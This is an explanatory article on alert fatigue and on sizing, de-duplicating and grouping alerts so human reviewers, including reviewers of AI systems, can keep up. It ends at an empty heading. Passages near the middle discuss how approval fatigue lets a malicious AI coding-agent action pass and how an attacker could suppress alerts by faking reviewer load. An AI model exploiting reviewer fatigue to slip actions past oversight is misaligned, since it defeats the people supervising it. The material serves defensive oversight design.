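# Alert caps, priority tiers and de-duplication: keeping AI alerts within what human reviewers can handle

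## What goes wrong when people receive too many alerts

Many systems that watch for danger alert a person instead of acting themselves. An *alert* here is any machine-generated message that asks a person to look at something and decide. A *reviewer* is the person who decides, such as a nurse, analyst, operator or moderator. Reviewers have limited time and attention, and when they get too many alerts, or too many pointless ones, they respond to fewer of them or look at them less carefully. Hospitals and security teams call this *alert fatigue*. Process plants had the problem long before machine-learning models were involved, and one of the best-documented cases is an oil refinery in Wales.

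### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994 a severe electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, investigated. According to its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbon into a vessel with no working outlet. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas away for burning and could not handle liquid. An outlet pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon. The resulting cloud ignited about 110 metres away.

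The explosion came about five hours after the trouble started, so the operators had time to find the fault, but for much of that time alarms arrived every two or three seconds. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, reports that in the last 11 minutes two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Most of the system's 2,040 alarms appeared as "high" priority, though many were purely informative, so the display did not distinguish the few safety-related alarms from the rest. Several operators missed the liquid building up.

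The alarms made the fault harder to see during the hours when someone could still have stopped it, but they did not cause the leak. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, control screens without a proper overview, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. HSE's 1997 report recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms from others, that alarms stay within the number an operator can monitor, and that the plant's ultimate safety should not depend on anyone's response to an alarm. The accident also led HSE to produce general guidance on alarms. Its principles, as HSE now states them, include a defined response for every alarm and enough time for the operator to carry it out.

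### Who reviews AI alerts now

A typical refinery alarm sounds when one measurement crosses a fixed limit. Many newer alerts come from models that estimate a risk from a large number of signals, but a person still has to review them.

In hospitals that person is often a nurse. Kaiser Permanente (2026), an American health system, runs a program called Advance Alert Monitor in 21 hospitals in Northern California. An algorithm analyses electronic health data to identify patients who may deteriorate, up to 12 hours ahead. When a patient's risk passes a threshold, a remote team of specialised nurses reviews the case and works with the bedside staff on the care plan. The remote team is there partly to screen alerts so that bedside staff are not interrupted needlessly (Kaiser Permanente, 2020).

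Security teams can receive very large numbers of alerts, though counts vary widely. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, mostly from predefined rules rather than learned models, and from 2020 software handled some of them without human involvement. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in security work, gives much lower figures of roughly 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and near 1,000 for the largest. Much of the gap probably comes from what each source counts, since Yang and colleagues include raw alerts that no analyst opened.

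AI developers also use human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag ChatGPT accounts or conversations that may involve violence. Trained staff then read the flagged activity in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent.

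### Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

The same arithmetic applies to all of these reviewers. Suppose a detector scans 100,000 user sessions a day, of which 50 are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all watched cases that are harmful, is 0.05%. The detector's *hit rate*, the share of harmful cases that it flags, is 80%, so it finds 40 and misses 10. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 1%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,950 harmless sessions. The reviewers get about 1,040 alerts a day, 40 of them real. The *predictive value*, the share of alerts that are real, is 40 divided by 1,040, or about 3.8%.

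In general:

predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

A 1% false-alarm rate means that the detector flags 1% of harmless sessions. This is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which is 96% in the invented example. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because this detector classifies about 99% of sessions correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% correctly.

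Even a good detector can raise mostly false alerts when harmful sessions are rare. Before any flag, the odds that a session is harmful are 50 to 99,950, or about 1 to 2,000. A harmful session is 80 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (80% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 80, which brings them to about 1 to 25.

Changing one number at a time in the invented example shows which of them matter most:

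| Change | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | about 1,000 | 3.8% |
| Hit rate rises to 100% | 50 | about 1,000 | 4.8% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 40 | about 100 | 29% |
| Harmful sessions rise to 1,000 a day | 800 | 990 | 45% |

Achieving a perfect hit rate barely raises the predictive value (the share of alerts that are real), while cutting false alarms tenfold raises it a great deal. A higher base rate would also raise it a great deal, but designers usually can't control the base rate and wouldn't want to increase it. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit Axelsson with formalising this problem for security alerts, and they consider it still a main driver of alert fatigue two decades later.

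Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a widely available model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used 31,951 hospital stays at one health system near Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold they chose, the model flagged 650 of the 1,049 stays with sepsis (a hit rate of 62%) and roughly 3,800 of the stays without it (a false-alarm rate of 12.4%). Its predictive value was 14.5%, so there were about six false alerts for each true one.

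Even that figure overstates the model's performance, because it counts each stay once. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and each one can trigger another alert. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the predictions hour by hour through each stay, the predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The model was running silently, so no clinician saw these alerts, and the study measured their quality but not alert fatigue. The researchers used the generic version of the model and expect that tuning it to local patients would improve it.

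Yang and colleagues found a much more lopsided ratio at the supercomputing centre, where only 0.01% of the network alerts were linked to a true attack. Few of the others were mistakes by the detector. At least 27% recorded real attacks that failed, and another 49% were *benign triggers*, where the rule correctly matched an event that had an innocent explanation, such as old software that the organisation knowingly keeps. Benign triggers give reviewers much the same problem as detector mistakes, since someone has to know the innocent explanation before closing the alert. Despite their volume, the network alerts could not have detected four of the 11 true attacks in the period.

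### Overload and desensitisation

The scoping review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerting reported mainly negative effects. Some studies described staff ignoring alarms or deliberately disabling them. Ndichu and colleagues report that security analysts use blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the tool's own severity score. A skilled attacker can use the gaps these habits leave.

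Why people do this is less settled. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two explanations that writers tend to conflate. The first is *cognitive overload*, in which reviewers receive more information than they have the time or mental resources to sift, and uninformative alerts add to the problem. The second is *desensitisation*, in which reviewers grow used to an alert through repeated exposure, so it works best when it is new and becomes less effective after that.

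Both explanations can be true, but they call for different designs. If overload is the main cause, the remedy is to send fewer uninformative alerts and to reduce or simplify the work around them. If desensitisation is the main cause, cutting the total may achieve little, and it is better to retire old alerts or change how they look so that they seem new again. A team that mistakes overload for desensitisation could spend months changing the look of alerts it should have stopped sending.

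There is evidence both that alerts overload reviewers and that reviewers respond less to repeated alerts over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts (dismissed them without taking the suggested action) before a clean-up of irrelevant ones and 86% after it. They also cite a study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Their own test, in primary care, supported the overload explanation. However, an influential earlier review had found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, which counts against the idea that volume alone causes the problem.

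Predictive value may help explain this. Ancker and colleagues point to *probability matching*, people's tendency to act on a signal about as often as the signal proves correct. A reviewer in the invented example who behaved this way would act on about one alert in 26, and it might not be the right one.

### How alert fatigue feels to staff

Override counts cannot show what reviewers are thinking, so Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The interviews, about half an hour each, covered the alerts in the doctors' electronic record systems. The doctors described three different things as alert fatigue.

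Sometimes the doctors did not notice the alert. One said of messages about expiring medications that "my eyes will gloss over it". Sometimes they recognised the type of alert from its title or colour and dismissed it without reading further, which another doctor compared to whack-a-mole. Sometimes they read the alert, and working out what it meant and what to do about it wore them out.

Only the third kind consistently felt like fatigue. Many of the doctors considered skimming efficient, and it may often be. But they saw skimming and not noticing as the greater danger to patients, because both can make someone miss an important alert. Some had seen missed doses, or prescriptions for drugs to which the patient was allergic. If a designer only asks reviewers whether they feel tired, the people most likely to miss something could therefore say no. Response times are also ambiguous, since a quick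 dismissal can come from an expert who recognised the case or from someone clicking on reflex. Newton and colleagues recommend using system data and staff reports together.

The interviews partly support both explanations. Doctors said that their early anxiety about alerts faded with repetition, and that after a mistake they paid attention for a while and then slipped back, which sounds like desensitisation. Others found alerts so laborious to interpret that they eventually gave up and overrode them quickly. In their case, overload seems to cause the automatic clicking that an observer might attribute to habit. One doctor doubted that changing an alert's appearance, the usual remedy for desensitisation, would help. After an alert had popped up 20 times in a day, the doctor said, people would stop paying attention whether it came "in red or rainbow or purple".

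The doctors objected to alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, that arrived several at once, or that popped up when they had opened a patient's chart to do something else. They rarely complained about volume alone. One doctor said that messages sent to a whole team got lower priority because "it's everyone's job".

This is a small study of junior doctors in urban hospitals, and it relies on what they remember and are willing to say. As far as the researchers knew, the alerts were also all rule-based. Newton and colleagues suggest that AI alerts might cause the opposite failure, with busy staff accepting them automatically because they are usually right. That is plausible where the predictive value is high, but Tuttle and colleagues measured values of only 4% to 15% for sepsis. At that level, the older problem of staff dismissing alerts seems more likely.

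The design steps have a natural order because each supplies something the next one needs. The designer first measures how many alerts the reviewers can judge properly, then merges duplicates, sets the threshold at which the detector raises an alert, sorts the alerts into priority tiers and caps the top tier. Each alert that gets through then needs a confidence score and a reason. Finally, the designer tests whether the reviewers still catch what matters.

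## Working out how many alerts a reviewer can handle

A designer first needs to know the *review capacity*, the number of alerts a team can judge properly in a given time. Process plants have had published limits since 1999, when the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British-based industry body, issued its guide EEMUA 191. The fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation issued its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and updated it in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard, IEC 62682, dates from 2014, with a newer edition in 2022. Both standards are in line with EEMUA 191, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

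### Limits for process plants

Industrial plants call their alerts *alarms* and the people who respond to them *operators*. An operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes on average over a long period, and two every ten minutes is roughly the most that one person can manage. An operator should not receive more than ten in any single ten-minute period. A higher rate is called an *alarm flood*. Under EEMUA's rule, a flood lasts until fewer than five new alarms arrive in a ten-minute period (VanCamp, 2016, *Alarm Management By the Numbers*).

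*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, explains the long-run figure. An operator takes ten minutes on average to assess the situation, act, and see the process recover before being ready for the next alarm.

EEMUA also grades the rates in between, and *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces its scales. For the long-run average, five to ten alarms per ten minutes is "likely to be over-demanding" and more than ten is very likely unacceptable. The scale for the ten minutes after a major upset is more lenient. Fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and above 100 the operator will very likely give up on the alarm system. In the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms, an average of about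 125 per operator every ten minutes.

Many plants have run far above these limits. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from a professional body for the energy industry, compares EEMUA's recommendations with figures from actual plants:

| | Average alarms per ten minutes | Peak alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 1 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 6 | 220 |
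| Petrochemicals | 9 | 180 |
| Power | 8 | 350 |
| Other | 5 | 180 |

These averages are rough. The same table gives oil and gas plants 1,200 alarms a day, which is about eight per ten minutes, not six.

Reising and Montgomery found lower averages in 90 monthly data sets from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The mean was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and the median 1.77. About a third of the consoles met the recommendation of less than one. Companies had better data for their better consoles, so these figures probably make the industry look better than it is. No console stayed under the flood line throughout, and 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms.

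A week with a good average can still include dangerous floods of alarms. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* gives the example of a week that averages 138 alarms a day, or 0.96 per ten minutes, which is well within the limit. That week could include one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. An operator who can handle at most ten alarms per ten minutes would be unable to handle 182 of them. Anyone measuring a review team's load should look at its busiest periods as well as its daily average.

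### Experiments with different alarm rates

The official limits did not come from experiments. VanCamp says they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) describes EEMUA's numbers as mostly consensus estimates. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of oil companies, control-system vendors and academics, paid Louisiana State University to test them.

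Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, ran 39 volunteers, mainly engineering and construction students, through ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator. Each ten-minute scenario had one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms. Participants saw every rate twice, once with the alarms listed by time and once with them grouped by priority. Response times were almost identical from one alarm to ten. They were significantly longer at 20, although grouping by priority reduced the increase. The limit for these participants was therefore somewhere between ten and 20 alarms in ten minutes.

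The test was easier than real work because it lasted only ten minutes, but harder because a third of the alarms were high priority, compared with the 5% or so that real plants aim for. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) followed up by testing 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs with a realistic mix of priorities, at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes.

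*How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two of the people behind the research, reports that the professionals took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form. They kept up their speed on high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

The queue forms when alarms bring more work than the operator has time for. Fifteen alarms in ten minutes, at 19 seconds each, take 285 of the 600 seconds available, so the operator is busy a little under half the time. Thirty alarms at 26 seconds each need 780 seconds, so the operator falls three minutes further behind every ten minutes, and after an hour about 40 alarms are waiting. The true backlog may have been smaller, because some of the 26 seconds could be time an alarm spent waiting while the operator dealt with another.

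When the professionals repeated part of the student test, the two groups did about equally well at ten alarms per ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. Timing reviewers on a quiet day may therefore not show which of them can cope with a busy one.

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group led by Honeywell, produced a separate estimate. Reising, Downs and Bayn used the method in 2004, and Reising and Montgomery describe it. The 2004 team used video recordings of operators responding to upsets in realistic simulator training. They listed each action the operators took, counted how often it occurred, and timed it. The total averaged about 49 seconds per alarm. Earlier research on mental workload had suggested keeping people busy no more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds, or about one alarm a minute, which agrees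 with the official threshold for an alarm flood of ten alarms in ten minutes.

The consortium's 49 seconds is about twice the Louisiana figure. This is probably partly because the Louisiana experiments removed all other tasks to find an upper limit, while the consortium timed operators who were also trying to bring a simulated plant under control.

### Whether false alarms use up capacity

Most designers who want to relieve reviewers try to remove false alerts, which both lowers the number of alerts and raises the share that are real. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. They asked 45 people to sort a scrolling list of alarm messages into four target types or "non-target". Participants filled any spare time with a second task, comparing rotated figures. New messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6%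 or 10% of them were targets. Five people were assigned to each of the nine combinations of arrival rate and target share.

People detected targets less well when messages came every second than when they came every four or eight seconds. Detection did not differ significantly between the four- and eight-second rates, or when the share of messages that were targets rose from 2% to 10%.

For the invented example from the previous section, where 3.8% of alerts are real, this suggests that removing false alerts would help mainly by giving reviewers more time for each remaining alert. But the evidence for this is weak. With five people in a group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and it did not test shares above 10%. The participants also had to classify every message, whereas the clinicians in the previous section could dismiss an alert unread. A low predictive value may be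 harmful because people learn to dismiss alerts that way.

### Are the official limits too strict?

David Strobhar is a human-factors engineer who helps run the Center for Operator Performance. In Hand's *How to Build a Better Operator*, he calls ten alarms in ten minutes a very conservative limit and suggests that 20 to 25 might be possible with better operators and displays. Automation World also reports that Strobhar thinks the students' steady performance up to ten alarms seems to contradict EEMUA's label of "very likely to be unacceptable".

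The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because in the scales that Reising and Montgomery reproduce, that label applies to a long-run average of more than ten alarms per ten minutes. For a burst after an upset, which is closer to what the students faced, EEMUA calls anything under ten manageable. The Louisiana experiments tested bursts of up to an hour, so they are weak evidence on whether one alarm every ten minutes is the right average for months of work.

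Strobhar's higher numbers also leave little spare time. At 26 seconds each, 23 alarms fill ten minutes, and the 80% ceiling would allow only about 18. The journal version of the student study, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), recommends no more than one alarm a minute, the same rate as the official flood line.

How many alarms an operator can handle depends largely on how much work each one takes. Hollifield, who sits on the ISA-18.2 committee and works for an alarm-management company, gives the example of a tank with three inlets and three outlets. A high-level alarm could come from too much flow through one or more inlets or too little through one or more outlets, so the operator has to check all six flows against their expected values. An operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. When an alarm reports a stopped pump, the operator usually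 only has to restart it, and can handle several of those alarms in ten minutes. On this view, an operator can handle ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods if the alarms are simple.

A reviewer's other work matters as much as the alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a test with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, who each handled four simulated compressor failures while a hidden valve fault developed. Filtering cut the alarms from about 250 to about five in two of the scenarios, and automation cut the control actions operators had to take from about 120 to about eight in two. Both changes lowered the operators' own ratings of their workload, but only the automation reduced the amount of gas the plant had to burn off before the operator found the fault.

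The official limits therefore seem reasonable for operators who are also running a plant. Experienced operators can exceed the flood line for a while if the alarms are simple and they have little else to do. A designer who relies on the higher numbers should be sure both conditions hold.

### Calculating capacity for longer reviews

The plant limits do not apply directly to AI alerts. An operator who answers an alarm in 26 seconds already knows the plant and usually has a set response. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation or login has to read it, look up the history, decide what happened and record the decision. At ten minutes a case, the "very likely acceptable" rate of one alert every ten minutes would fill the reviewer's whole day. Ten alerts in ten minutes would take an hour and 40 minutes to review.

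*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where errors are costly, gives the condition V × L ≤ C, which also applies to alerts. V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the time needed to review one item properly, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L is larger than C, the team has to leave some items unreviewed or review some less thoroughly.

In the invented example, six reviewers each have six hours a day for review, or 2,160 minutes in total. At ten minutes an alert, they can review at most 216 alerts a day. The detector raises about 1,040 a day, which would take 10,400 minutes to review. *Utilisation*, the share of reviewers' available time taken up by arriving alerts, is therefore 10,400 ÷ 2,160, or about 480%. The team can properly review only about one alert in five, and the backlog grows by more than 800 alerts a day even if reviewers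 use all their available time.

Planning for 216 alerts a day would also be too high. At 80% utilisation, the team can handle about 172 a day, or roughly 29 per reviewer. Reviewing all 1,040 alerts at that pace, without changing the detector, would take about 36 reviewers. The remaining design steps have to cut the 1,040 alerts to about 172 without losing too many of the 40 real ones.

The result depends on the figure for review time, and good figures are scarce. *From Hype to ROI* found no standard way to measure security analysts' effort per alert. Published industry figures mostly give elapsed time, such as time to acknowledge or resolve an alert, which includes periods when nobody is working on it. The paper's model therefore uses experienced practitioners' assumptions of ten minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. It assigns 20% of that time to the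 first look, 50% to analysis and 30% to documentation. Under those assumptions, a team that times only the analysis would estimate its capacity at twice the true figure.

A few long cases can also take up a great deal of capacity, so the calculation should use the average review time, including those cases. If nine in ten reviews in the invented example took ten minutes and the tenth took an hour, the typical review would still take ten minutes, but the average would be 15 and the team's maximum would fall from 216 alerts a day to 144.

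Reviewers hurry when the queue is long, as the Louisiana operators did with low-priority alarms, so timing an overloaded team gives a short review time and overstates how many alerts the team can handle. It is safer to time reviewers when the queue is short, on a representative sample of cases, and to have a second person check whether the decisions were right.

### Why waiting times rise steeply near full use

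Planning to fill only 80% of reviewers' time leaves them room to clear the queues that form when several alerts arrive together. Reviewers can only catch up during quieter periods, and they can't save idle minutes from a quiet hour for a busy one. The closer the team is to full use, the fewer quiet periods there are and the longer the queues last.

The simplest model in queueing theory puts numbers on this. It has one reviewer, alerts that arrive at random, and review times that vary at random around an average. Call the utilisation u. In a steady state, the queue must grow from n cases to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 back to n. Since alerts arrive at u times the rate at which a busy reviewer finishes them, having n + 1 cases on hand must be u times as likely as having n. At 80% utilisation each longer queue is therefore only 20% less likely than the one before it, so long queues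 are common. Averaging over all the possible lengths gives

average number of cases on hand = u ÷ (1 − u)

A new alert waits for all the alerts ahead of it to be reviewed, so its average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) review times, where u is the reviewer's utilisation. With ten-minute reviews, that is 4 × 10 = 40 minutes at 80% utilisation and 19 × 10 = 190 minutes at 95%.

Six reviewers who share one queue do much better, because an alert goes to whoever is free first. The standard formula for several servers, known as Erlang C, gives the figures in the right-hand column:

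| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, six reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | under 1 minute |
| 80% | 40 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | about 12 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | about 29 minutes |

Sharing a queue shortens the wait at every level of workload, but the wait still rises steeply as reviewers approach capacity. In the shared queue, going from 80% to 95% of capacity adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait about seven times as long. Above 100%, the queue keeps growing, so there is no average wait to calculate.

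Waits in a real queue can be shorter or longer than in this model. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average wait with a single reviewer would halve. If alerts come in bursts, as they did in Hollifield's example, waits are longer. The model also assumes that someone is always on duty. If a detector runs all night but the team works only by day, alerts will already be waiting when the first reviewer starts.

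The acceptable wait depends on the harm a delay could cause. A four-minute average may be fine for a suspicious login but too slow for a patient who is getting worse. An average also hides the longest waits, so a team with urgent alerts should check those too.

Long queues can also change how people review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose members check AI-written drafts while other tasks wait. Time spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so checking causes more total delay as the queue grows, and a sensible reviewer begins to check only the drafts that look riskier. Checking also lengthens the queue, which increases the delay further. If real reviewers behave this way, an overloaded team's queue may look stable because its members have stopped checking carefully. The paper derives this from a model and does not show that reviewers do it, but the Louisiana operators did something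 similar when they gave low-priority alarms less time.

### How capacity changes during a shift

The calculation so far treats a reviewer's sixth hour as equal to the first, which may be wrong. Since the 1940s, experiments on *vigilance*, sustained attention to rare signals, have found that people miss more signals as the watch goes on, often within the first half hour. In the invented example, a reviewer who judges 29 randomly chosen alerts a day would see about one real case and close the rest as false. With so few real cases, a reviewer may also lose attention, though perhaps more slowly than someone watching a screen, because each alert demands a decision.

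*Flow-by-Flow* deals with this by separating a reviewer's maximum capacity from their *effective* capacity, which can fall with fatigue or overload. The formula stays the same, but C shrinks as the day goes on. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) extends this idea to AI coding agents, which write and run code and pause to ask a person to approve risky actions. It compares a safeguard that asks for approval five times a day with one that asks 500 times. By the 300th routine approval, the person is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action is more likely to get through under the second safeguard. These results also come from modelling, here using real scored agent actions, rather than from a study of human reviewers.

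Performance can also drop over a run of working days. Hand reports that Strobhar found operators' error rates held steady for eight consecutive days and doubled on the ninth. The article gives no details of how the researchers measured this, so it can't support an exact rule about rosters. But it suggests that good test results from a few days can't show how a team performs at the end of a long stretch. The Louisiana runs lasted an hour each, so they don't show whether alarm handling also gets worse over several days.

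Interruptions also reduce capacity. Hollifield describes an alarm as an intentional interruption, and every reviewer also has meetings, handovers and questions from colleagues. The Chemical Processing article on alarm rates argues that a published limit means little unless it specifies how much other work the operator has. For a review team, this means counting only the hours free for review, six per person in the invented example, and including the time it takes to return to a case after an interruption. If interruptions added two minutes to each ten-minute review, the maximum would fall from 216 to 180 alerts a day.

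A team can check for these effects by comparing decisions from early and late in the shift, or from the first and last days of a run. If late decisions are faster and wrong more often, the planned capacity is too high. Breaks, shorter review blocks and a change of task can help, but they take time out of the 36 hours.

### Estimating reviewers' load as they work

A capacity figure from last month may be wrong today if half the team is handling an incident, so some researchers propose estimating load continuously. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents work with one another, recommends setting a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer, risk level and period. The platform would track the age of waiting requests, each reviewer's approvals per hour, the time they spend looking at each request (the *dwell time*), how often they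 override or escalate, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. When the load passes the limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers.

Most of these signals are already in the logs of an ordinary case-management tool, so they are easy to collect, but they are also easy to misread. Twice as many approvals an hour could mean that the cases were easy, that the reviewer is good, or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Reviewers who know that their employer tracks how long each case stays open can leave one open while doing something else. A change from the same person's usual pace on the same type of alert is more informative than a raw count. The planted errors are the only signal on the list that directly tests whether the reviewer is still catching problems.

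Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating a reviewer's load from the surroundings instead of from the reviewer's clicks. Their example is a submarine sailor who operates the combat system and also watches security alerts from nearly 1,000 networked devices. The submarine already records what else needs the sailor's attention. Their draft rules set the load to high when, for example, there are more than 15 other vessels or objects to track, or when the submarine has manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour. At high load, the system would hold back low-value alerts, handle routine ones itself and show the sailor only the riskiest.

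Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals, including how fast the display changes, partly because an attacker could influence them. An intruder who could make the sailor look busy could get the system to hold back alerts. Any system that infers load from the number of alerts would have the same weakness, because an attacker can produce alerts deliberately. Conklin and colleagues also estimate separately how exposed the vessel is to a cyberattack, so that open communication links lower the threshold for alerting the sailor even when the sailor is busy. The system would record everything it handled alone and regularly send some routine cases to the sailor anyway.

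They have not yet tested any of this against how well people review. They describe the link between a busy environment and worse review as a hypothesis, and the thresholds in their rules still need to be calibrated against recorded data.

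## Removing duplicates and grouping related alerts

Long alert queues often contain many alerts about the same problem. A patient's risk score can cross the threshold every 15 minutes all night, and one broken database can set off an alert on every machine that uses it. *Grouping*, or de-duplication, merges alerts about the same event into one case, so a reviewer judges the event once.

Grouping comes first because, done well, it shortens the queue without dropping any event. It removes an alert from the queue only after attaching it to a case that a reviewer will open. By contrast, a higher threshold makes the detector miss more harmful sessions, and a cap keeps some alerts from reaching reviewers.

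A designer who sets the threshold before removing duplicates will overestimate the workload, raise the threshold further than necessary and lose real cases. Duplicates would also use up places under an alert cap, where ten copies of one event could crowd out nine other events.

### Matching alerts on a key

The simplest method is an exact match. The designer picks a few fields that every alert carries, such as the account and the type of harm, and joins them into a *key*. When an alert arrives, the software looks for an open case with the same key. If it finds one, it adds the alert to that case. Otherwise, it opens a new case. This method is fast and easy to explain to reviewers.

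The choice of fields decides what counts as the same event. Suppose that in the invented example one account has five flagged sessions in a day, four for suspected fraud and one for a violent threat:

| Fields in the key | Cases | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 5 | Reviewers look at the same account five times |
| Account and type of harm | 2 | Reviewers see the fraud once and the threat once |
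| Account | 1 | The threat may go unnoticed among the fraud alerts |
| Type of harm | 2, shared with other accounts | Unrelated people end up in the same case |

Exact matching fails when alerts describe the same thing in different fields. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem at a large internet company with more than 200,000 alert rules. Engineers had written separate rules for the same fault, using different fields, so one fault produced several alerts that didn't match.

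### Adding a time window

A key also needs a time limit, because the same account may cause a new problem next month. The usual solution is a time window, such as four hours, during which repeats only add to a count on the existing case. If a patient's sepsis score stayed above the threshold for a day and triggered an alert every 15 minutes, a four-hour window would reduce the number of alerts from 96 to six.

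The de-duplication window should run from the alert that opened it. If every repeat restarts the window, a problem that keeps repeating will never alert anyone again.

Alertmanager, which handles notifications for the open-source monitoring system Prometheus, is a well-documented example. According to Prometheus' *Alertmanager*, a network fault might cut hundreds of copies of a service off from their database, and each copy would raise its own alert. If the designer groups alerts by name and by cluster (a set of machines that work together), the engineer on duty gets one message listing every affected copy. Three settings control the timing, and Prometheus' *Configuration* gives their defaults:

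| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| group_wait | 30 seconds | Time to collect related alerts before sending the first message |
| group_interval | 5 minutes | Time to wait before sending a message about new alerts that joined the group |
| repeat_interval | 4 hours | Time to wait before sending an unchanged message again |

If the first copy fails at 9:00, then 30 seconds later the engineer gets a message covering everything that has failed by then. If more copies fail at 9:02, a second message follows at about 9:05. If nothing changes after that, the next reminder comes at about 13:05.

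Each setting reduces interruptions by delaying alerts. Prometheus's sample configuration delays database alerts by ten seconds instead of 30. These defaults suit computer faults, but settings for patient monitoring should be based on how quickly a patient can get worse.

### Muting alerts that follow from another alert

One fault can cause many kinds of alerts that don't share a key. If a whole cluster is unreachable, for example, alerts about its individual services add little. Alertmanager handles this with *inhibition*, in which one alert mutes others for as long as it is active. The designer specifies which alert does the muting, which alerts it mutes, and which fields, such as the cluster name, must match.

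When applying inhibition rules, Alertmanager treats a missing field as an empty one, so two alerts that both lack a cluster name count as having the same cluster. A fault in one place could then mute unrelated alerts elsewhere.

Process plants use similar logic. Stanton and colleagues describe systems that show an alarm only after a pump has run for ten seconds, hide certain alarms during start-up or shutdown, or add a short delay so that a reading hovering around its limit doesn't trigger repeated alarms.

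All of these rules rest on the assumption that related alerts share a cause. When a cluster is unreachable, most of its other alerts probably follow from that, but one might have a separate cause. Inhibition is riskier than matching on a key because the reviewer doesn't see a muted alert, even as an entry in a list.

### Grouping by person, machine or incident

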